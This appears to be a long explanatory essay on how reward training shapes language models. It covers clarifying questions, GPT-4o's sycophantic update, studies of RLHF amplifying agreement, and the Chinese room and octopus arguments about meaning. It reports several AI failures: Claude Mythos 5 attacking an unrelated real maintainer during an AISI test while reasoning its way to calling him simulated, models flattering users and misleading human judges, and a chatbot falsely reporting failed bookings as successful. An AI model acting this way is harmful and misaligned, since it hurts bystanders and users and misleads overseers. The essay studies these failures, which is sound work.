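The probe clearly helped Granite and Gemma, made Qwen worse and made no reliable difference to Ministral. Better detection would have added little, because even perfect timing raised scores by less than 8 percentage points over the probe's and left Qwen below its ordinary score. The researchers conclude that the main remaining problem is how models use a clarification once they have it. In 62% to 77% of the conversations, the model also asked at least one question that the user's remaining facts couldn't answer.

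Good questions also had little chance to help in this test, because the simulated user would eventually have supplied every detail anyway. A question could mainly prevent a premature answer, and premature answers did little harm in this study. In the muffin conversation, the probe missed the third turn and Qwen answered $144, but it corrected itself to $108 after the user mentioned the donation. In the split-instruction test, by contrast, models that guessed early tended to do worse. A well-timed question might help more with real users, who may never mention a detail or may stop reading at $144.

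Without intervention, the four models answered prematurely in 92% to 99% of the conversations. On single questions, a one-line instruction to decline when the answer wasn't available raised the share of correct responses from 32–43% to 58–66%. This worked better than using the probe. The models could evidently make more use of what they registered than they normally did.

That fits the idea that training encourages answering. In Wang and colleagues' ICPO experiment, two Qwen2.5 chatbots more often answered incomplete questions directly after ordinary RLVR on maths problems. If rewards changed only the habit of answering, a probe should detect missing information equally well before and after that training. Kamiński and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, so rewards may have strengthened the signal of missing information, weakened it or left it unchanged.

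### Calling an action harmful and doing it anyway

The sharpest contrast between what a model can say about a situation and what it does comes from an accident during a July 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character during the original incident, so it might simply have misunderstood the situation.

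Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

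After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But the attack rate stayed the same as clarifications were added, and with all 16 the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. A simple misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because the model could judge the attack correctly from the same summary when asked.

The model wasn't ignoring the summary, either. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Facts that only implied it shouldn't attack had not changed its behavior.

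Most other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. Six of the seven models the researchers compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

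The models' answers to a direct question don't show that they knew the attack was harmful when they carried it out. The question itself may have produced the judgement, much as Chen and colleagues' unfinished sentence led a chatbot to work out the user's gender. When models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. In the rest, the model may never have considered the harm, or the network may have represented it without the model writing about it. Järviniemi and colleagues studied what the models wrote and did, not their activations, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

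When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the replays with all 16 clarifications, it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support that. One bad reason it gave was that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, which many real programmers use. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning.

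Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. If training favours models that complete their tasks, it may also favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They also suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Either account would explain how a model could recognise harm in one setting and disregard it in another. But they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect.

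The later model Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, which might mean that Anthropic's training had improved. But its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in a test, and models that suspect a test generally don't attack.

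## GPT-4o's flattery: when approval is the reward

A chatbot that picks up what its user believes and hopes for may give better advice, or it may just tell the user what they want to hear. Pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

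### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder wrote that they embraced hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations celebrating this. ChatGPT supplied several, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

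OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, from 2 May, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. In its early assessment, it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account doesn't mention a version trained without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much difference that data made.

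Before the release, the update scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reaction. The user trial had the same weakness as the comparisons of InstructGPT with earlier models, because it measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to get.

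### How assistants give way

Researchers had known about the problem for years. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They asked each one to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, and sometimes added that they really liked or disliked the text. The assistants' comments on the same text became warmer or harsher to match.

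The assistants also gave way under mild pressure. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted this and asked if it was sure, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions where the researchers challenged it.

Another test used 15 famous poems whose authors every assistant could name when asked. But when a user asked for an analysis of a poem and attributed it to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error without correcting it, so ignorance can't explain the mistake.

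To test whether people reward such behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

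The researchers then tested the effects of selecting replies, or training a model, to score well with the reward model used for Claude 2, which had learned partly from the same data. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a false attribution. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, false attributions and comments biased towards the user's taste became more common, though both were already present when that stage began.

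A further experiment may explain why the results were mixed. For 266 common misconceptions, the researchers compared corrections with persuasive replies that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the persuasive reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive reply scored higher 45% of the time. People's choices also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

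### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when a reward makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the ideal result of preference training, in which each reply's old probability is multiplied by a weight, exp(reward / β), and rescaled. For a user with a false belief:

change in the share of agreeing replies = p × (1 − p) × (a − c) / Z

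Here p is the share of the original model's replies that agree with the false belief, a is the average weight of those replies, c is the average weight of the replies that correct it, and Z is the average weight of all replies. Agreement increases exactly when a is greater than c. If the original model almost never agrees, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify.

Fine-tuning can make a model agree with users more often even when corrections earn a higher reward on average. Suppose 30% of a model's replies agree with the user and the other 70% correct the user. Every correction earns 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies earn 0, and one in ten is unusually charming and earns 5, so the agreeing replies average 0.5. With β at 1, the agreeing replies have an average weight of about 15.7, compared with 2.7 for corrections, and their share rises from 30% to 71%.

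Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the models scored agreeing replies higher on average than corrections. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

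They also suggest that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person may share the mistake. If this conjecture is right, thumbs-up data should be especially prone to this bias. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's replies mostly judged answers to other people's prompts.

People's preference for agreement is weaker than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable reply in 24.9%, with the rest tied. The gap was about 11 percentage points there, 9 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries. It was often largest where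 the user was right, so people can have good reason to prefer agreement. A reward model trained on their choices may still learn to favor agreement in general.

### Flattery before reward training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues compared three open models at each stage of training, using three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about maths or medicine when the user objects. The second, the opinion test, measures agreement with a user's stated views, where 50% would be neutral. The third, the social test, covers habits such as validating people who ask for advice and accepting their assumptions.

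| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
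| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Base models abandoned correct answers more often than the finished chatbots did. Because base models predict text, they may simply have been continuing a conversation in which one speaker insists and the other gives in, which would have little to do with pleasing anyone. On the social test, by contrast, sycophancy rose sharply during SFT and then hardly changed.

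Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the SFT versions already scored at least 92% as high as the models did after preference training. This ratio makes the later stages look less important on the opinion test, because a neutral model would score 50% rather than zero. Measured from 50%, OLMo 3's SFT version had only about two thirds of the finished model's bias.

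Most of OLMo 3's later increase on that test came in its last stage, which combined RLVR with rewards for general chat. A language model scored the chat replies and may have given higher scores to those that agreed with the user, so rewards for correct answers may not explain the increase. Tülu 3's last stage used only rewards based on checks a program could make, and its score rose by just 1.5 points.

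These results count against the claim that preference training creates sycophancy, at least in small open models. Human approval could still be partly responsible, because other chatbots wrote much of the SFT data, and a model that imitates their replies can pick up habits they learned in preference training.

### What the user wants and what the user needs

Flattery requires some sensitivity to context, because a system can't reliably tell people what they want to hear unless it detects what that is and adjusts its reply. When Sharma and colleagues kept an argument the same and changed only the user's attitude to it, the assistants' replies changed. A similar result would count in a model's favour if the experiment tested whether the model had noticed an indirect request.

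Repeating an opinion that the user has just stated may take little more than copying, but models can also learn subtler cues. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them to give in. Others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them using descriptions of their character and encourage them, while still advising the rest appropriately.

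The chatbot had given sound advice to nearly everyone before this training. Rewards therefore made it respond to a difference between users that had barely affected its replies before. If understanding context only meant adjusting replies to the person, this would be one of the clearest cases of reward training improving that understanding.

But the improvement was in earning good ratings. Someone tempted to take drugs may want encouragement but need help resisting. The hunger affirmations matched the request, even in tone, but did not address the symptoms of starvation the user had described. A person who understood the situation would have seen those symptoms as the most important part of the message.

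Rewarding a model for approval teaches it about users' needs only where those needs affect their ratings. Suppose two people are excited about leaving their jobs to start a business, but one has savings and customers and the other has neither. If both would give encouragement a thumbs-up and a warning a thumbs-down, their ratings give the model no reason to answer them differently. The model might still warn the second person because of what it learned in pretraining, but the reward would make that less likely.

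What users want is often what they need. The user may be right, or may need comfort more than advice, and a model that objected to everything would be just as insensitive as one that agreed with everything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users and tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The share of replies that agreed inappropriately ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so a finished chatbot need not be sycophantic.

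On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The two groups of messages were balanced for subject and stakes. The models evidently responded to whether a correction would be welcome, even though a user who doesn't want one may need it just as much.

When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were adapting to the particular user. Networks form internal estimates of their users, and in this case more information about the user made their answers worse.

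### Approval without correctness

A reply can also please people by seeming right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had models write programs and answer questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer. They then paid people to judge whether the output was correct, allowing three minutes for a question and ten for a program. The story questions used two reward models, one trained on general preferences and the other on judgements of similar arguments. The programming reward was based on only the two easiest tests, to imitate a hurried human tester.

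| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their wrong answers about stories, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

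Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code in the story experiments cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that in 86% to 88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models' input didn't include the story. With so little information, a model could still learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

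Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then gave both the chatbot and the general reward model the full story, used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in their copy of the original experiment. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, for which cuts affected about a third of the problems.

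The original results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people, and better evidence of what happens when the judge can't check the answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings.

### What developers can do about it

One remedy is to collect better judgements. When a user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, raters in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Raters in Community Alignment chose it 2.3 points less often. This suggests that who rates the replies and what they are asked to do make a large difference. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the two datasets to see whether the chatbots would differ too. More careful raters also won't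 help much if they can't recognise the error, as with Sharma and colleagues' harder misconceptions.

Developers can reward accuracy directly when answers can be checked. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding true correctness improved the models' answers and made their wrong answers much less likely to mislead people. This supports the approach for tasks with known answers, but the benefit may not extend to other conversations. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), Tülu 3 still agreed with users' opinions 93.5% of the time. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty would prevent preference training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the model as little as possible. They haven't trained a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector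 of agreement, which is hard to build when a reply only implies that it agrees.

Written principles have a mixed record of preventing sycophancy. OpenAI released the April update even though its Model Spec, the company's published guide to model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy. But instructions can help if they are given to the reward model. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful replies to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, it selected less sycophantic replies than it did without the request.

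A principle can encourage flattery by accident, so its wording matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values they thought likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write scoring guides for them. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. Training a small Llama model with guides that promoted these values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 37.9% for a neutral guide and 36.9% for guides that promoted the opposite values. The effect was small, but it appeared for all 20 values.

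After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even if users liked the model. Such tests could catch a general tendency to flatter, but might miss flattery aimed at a few people. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard sycophancy tests when only 2% of its users had rewarded encouragement.

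Removing bad examples from the training data can also backfire. In another of their experiments, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

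## The Chinese room and the octopus: can reward supply meaning?

Even a chatbot that always comforted or corrected people at the right time might not mean anything by its replies. Two well-known thought experiments support this doubt. In the Chinese room, a man answers questions in a language he can't read, and in the other, an octopus joins a conversation about things it has never seen. Neither gets feedback on the answers, so rewards could conceivably make a difference.

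### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues could answer questions like whether the man ate the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, a view Searle called strong AI.

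To test this view, Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a lot of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules and passes back other symbols. He doesn't know it, but these are answers as good as a native speaker's. The argument then goes as follows:

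1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man runs the program.
3. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a later, more abstract version of the argument a derivation from axioms. The premises are that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that form alone can't produce content.

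Searle argues only against the idea that having the right program is enough for understanding. He says that machines can obviously think, since brains are machines, and allows that an artificial device with the brain's causal powers might also understand.

According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

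That answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. But processes inside people often do things the people themselves can't. For example, the visual system judges distance by comparing the images from the two eyes, a calculation most people couldn't do. Similarly, the memorised rules might form a second system that understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle considers this and objects that the two systems are nothing alike, because the man's English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

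A functionalist would reject that description. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies this view as the argument's real target. If the Chinese system keeps track of what the man ordered and why he left angry, and uses this to answer new questions, a functionalist can say that it knows the story is about a hamburger. The thought experiment mostly shows how odd it feels to say that causal role is enough for understanding, without settling whether it is.

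Proponents of the *robot reply* put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle puts the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the motors, but he doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. Searle adds that the proponents have already given up on strong AI, because they make understanding depend on causal connections with the world as well as on a program.

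Chatbots are neural networks, which are less like rule books than Schank's programs were. But Searle also discusses a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines a man running this simulation by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and argues that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

### The octopus on the cable

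Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the octopus version in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at detecting patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts B off and answers A itself.

The octopus can probably manage small talk. But one day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how it went. B could have built the catapult and reported what happened, but the octopus has never seen a coconut and can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", as B did about earlier inventions. A may be satisfied with that reply, but Bender and Koller argue that only A has given it any meaning. Later a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for advice. Bender and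 Koller predicted that the octopus would have nothing useful to offer.

They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of intents, the things speakers may want to achieve by using those expressions. M therefore consists of pairs of an expression and an intent. "Have you seen my phone?" can be paired with the intent of getting help to find a lost phone or the intent of showing off a new one. Understanding the sentence means working out which intent the speaker has. Since intents are usually about something outside language, Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text is given only the expressions and can't learn how they relate to intents.

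This argument has a gap, because a learner can sometimes infer what it never sees, as Othello-GPT inferred the state of the board from lists of moves. What A writes next depends on what A wants, so a good enough predictor may need some internal record of A's aims. Bender and Koller could answer that such a record only has the same structure as A's aims, and that nothing connects it to coconuts or bears.

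### Fish for good replies

Now suppose that A sends a fish down the cable after each good reply and an electric shock after each bad one.

The octopus already had some information about which of B's replies helped, because it had read messages such as "Thanks, that worked." Now it can try its own replies, see which ones earn fish, and adjust. It also has a reason to model the castaway. Reassurance might earn a fish when A is frightened and a shock when A wants directions, so an octopus that can tell these situations apart will earn more fish. Rewards had this effect on the therapy chatbot described earlier, which learned to pick out the few users who would reward bad advice.

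How much the octopus can learn about catapults depends on when A gives the reward. Suppose the octopus can describe two designs, one that works and one that collapses, and has no idea which is which. If A builds the catapult before judging, A might send a fish for 90% of replies that describe the working design and 10% of those that describe the other. A single fish then raises the probability that the described design works from 50% to 90%. If A judges as soon as the message arrives, and the two designs look equally good on paper, the fish shows only that A liked the message, and the probability stays at 50%.

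InstructGPT's contractors were mostly in the position of an A who judges the octopus's replies by reading them. RLVR is closer to building the catapult, at least when the reward depends on running a program to see whether it works. Even then, the octopus never sees a coconut and receives only text, fish and shocks.

The fish also make the octopus a misleading model of a chatbot, because an octopus gets hungry and so already has a goal that the fish can serve. In a network, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Science and Culture's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026) quotes a book by Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland, who write that current AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own". They think the goals behind a system's behaviour belong largely to the people who choose its training data and rewards. If they are right, the wish to help A may belong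 only to whoever chose to reward the octopus with fish.

Searle didn't discuss rewards, but his answer to the robot reply suggests how he might have responded. People could pass ticks and crosses into the room, along with English instructions for revising the rules after each one. The man's answers would improve, but he would know no more Chinese than before. This reconstruction has the same weakness as the original argument, because a defender of the systems reply would say that the improved system might understand more even if the man doesn't.

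Bender's likely response, also reconstructed here, is less simple, because Bender and Koller allowed in their 2020 paper that text combined with some connection to the world could teach a system some meaning. They discussed computer code with unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. They accepted that a system could learn something about the code's meaning from these tests if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. By the same reasoning, Bender could accept that a fish sent after a test flight carries a little information about the world, and still deny that a fish sent for a pleasing message does.

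Bender comments more directly on the people involved in training in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview published in November. She says companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible replies. For Bender, this helps explain why the systems seem human, but it doesn't give them a mind.

A critic who thinks that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning could say that rewards improve the octopus's grasp of "rope" if they teach it which conclusions about rope lead to working catapults. Others would say that the octopus didn't need rewards to refer to coconuts, because it picked up the word from people who already used it that way. These replies are also reconstructions, but two critics, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), explicitly argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that RLHF can help to connect a model's internal states to the world. They don't claim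 that this would amount to understanding.

### The prediction that failed

In an appendix, Bender and Koller also tested whether GPT-2 could complete "Three plus five equals". It couldn't, and they argued that no model trained purely on predicting text would be able to.

That prediction was wrong. Mukunda (2026) reports in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. This alone doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because leading models have had a great deal of training besides text prediction, including rewards. Base models are a fairer test. The Olmo 3 results showed that a base model can solve most of a set of school mathematics problems with far too little help to have taught it arithmetic. The blogger segyges also argues in *polly wants a better argument*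 that Bender and Koller's claim fails even for models trained only to predict text.

The coconut catapult would be a poor test now, because people have discussed it online since 2020 and a new model may have been trained on several good answers to it. But chatbots regularly help with practical problems that are new to them, such as finding a bug in a program somebody has just written. The newspaper columnist Thorbecke writes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that language models have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected".

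The octopus might still have failed, because it could learn only from two people's messages, and they may never have discussed how to fight off a bear. A chatbot was trained on millions of documents about bears, sticks, ropes and levers, written by people with first-hand experience of them. Its success shows that text contains far more practical knowledge than Bender and Koller supposed, and that a network can extract it.

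One part of the catapult example still holds. A asked how B's own catapult had turned out, and a chatbot can't truthfully answer that however much it has read, because it hasn't built one. It can say so, or offer an opinion of the design. If A rewards enthusiastic replies without checking them, the chatbot may learn to describe a test flight that never took place.

The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* separates the claim about what the octopus could do from the claim that learning meaning from form is a category error. The second claim doesn't depend on the first. If meaning is a relation to communicative intents, a system with no access to intents couldn't have learned meaning, even if its replies were perfect. Searle's argument is of this kind. He assumes that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so no advance in chatbots could count against his argument.

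The failed prediction still matters, because the bear and catapult examples were meant to reveal the missing meaning. They suggested that a system without meaning would eventually make a serious mistake. If it doesn't, the claim about meaning rests on the definition of meaning and the premise that the system has no access to intents.

### The argument from intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots write fluent and informative text, but argue that the text has no meaning. Their argument doesn't rely on any prediction about chatbots' performance.

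Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous sentences. Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the words don't settle which. They describe a case where context doesn't settle it either. Sita believes that she has seen the animal, while everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Most people would judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners all understood her differently.

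The argument then extends this to every word. Marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves, and different communities use them differently. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada, but may be about a car in Britain. A speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that which set it is also depends on the speaker's intentions.

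These intentions needn't be conscious. Sita doesn't have to think about conventions or decide which kind of bat to mention. It is enough that she has separate concepts of the two kinds and that her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this an implicit intention.

Finally, they argue that language models lack even implicit intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs mean nothing. A model breaks text into tokens, which often don't match units of meaning. It gives "bat" the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. All of its training is aimed at predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next one.

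People nevertheless learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by imagining an ant that happens to leave a trail in the sand resembling Sita's sentence. Someone who finds the trail will read it as about a bat, but the ant didn't say anything. The reader supplies what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning, by treating the marks as if a competent speaker had made them. When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, readers assume it means the animal, because that makes the answer relevant and true.

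The argument is weakest in its account of how models work. "Bat" starts out as the same list of numbers in every text, but the network then changes those numbers using information from the surrounding words. Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe language models as learning representations that depend on context. The point about tokens isn't decisive either, since letters aren't units of meaning, and readers combine them into words.

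If an implicit intention is an internal representation that explains what a speaker says, researchers can look for one. They could copy the activations for "bat" from a story about a cave into a story about cricket, and check whether the model then writes about wings. The box experiments have shown that this kind of change can predictably alter a model's answer. A positive result would satisfy much of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's description of an implicit intention.

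Their account of training is also incomplete. They describe fine-tuning as more prediction, in which human feedback may determine the correct continuation. That fits supervised fine-tuning, but RLHF scores the whole reply and has no correct continuation to predict. If training determines what a model implicitly aims at, a reward-trained model aims at something other than prediction. The most obvious candidate is approval, but wanting approval isn't yet intending to tell somebody something. ChatGPT's celebration of a user's hunger pangs is what one might expect from a system that wanted approval without intending to tell the user anything.

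Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue, without relying on these details, that a set of internal representations can have the right structure and still be open to many interpretations. For instance, a model may use "and" just as logic requires, but an electrical circuit that switches on only when both inputs are on has the same structure and needn't be about truth.

They extend this to a whole language by imagining a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on the community's text would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so the meanings can't have affected it.

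Rewards complicate this argument. If "coconut" meant something too heavy to throw, A would follow the octopus's instructions, the catapult would collapse, and the octopus would get a shock instead of a fish, so what the words mean would affect what the octopus learns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could stipulate that the fish and shocks stay the same too, and then the octopus would learn the same things. But a similar stipulation can be made about people. If different objects caused exactly the same input to Sita's senses, her brain would develop in the same way, and few would conclude that her words are meaningless. The argument therefore counts more against a model that learns only from text than against one whose rewards depend on what happens when people act on its replies. Most of the human ratings used to train chatbots don't meet that condition.

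### The mind behind the text

Bender still holds that the reader supplies any mind in a conversation with a chatbot. In the November interview with El Español, Bender says that people imagine a mind behind a text because human writers draw on context and knowledge when they produce language, but with a chatbot, "that mind doesn't exist". Bender had explained in February, in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), that readers do this by reflex. They consider what they know about an author's beliefs and what the author was trying to convey, and they can't easily stop when the text is synthetic. Searle had similarly argued that any meaning a computer's output appears to have is in the minds of its programmers and users.

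The reflex is real and is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot understands. But people would have that feeling whether or not the chatbot had a mind, since they also have it about human authors. So the reflex can't be evidence that the mind is missing, and that part of Bender's position needs separate support.

Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. Their claim is consistent with the 2020 definition and implies that neither the Navier-Stokes proof nor a perfect score on a test of implied meaning would change the conclusion.

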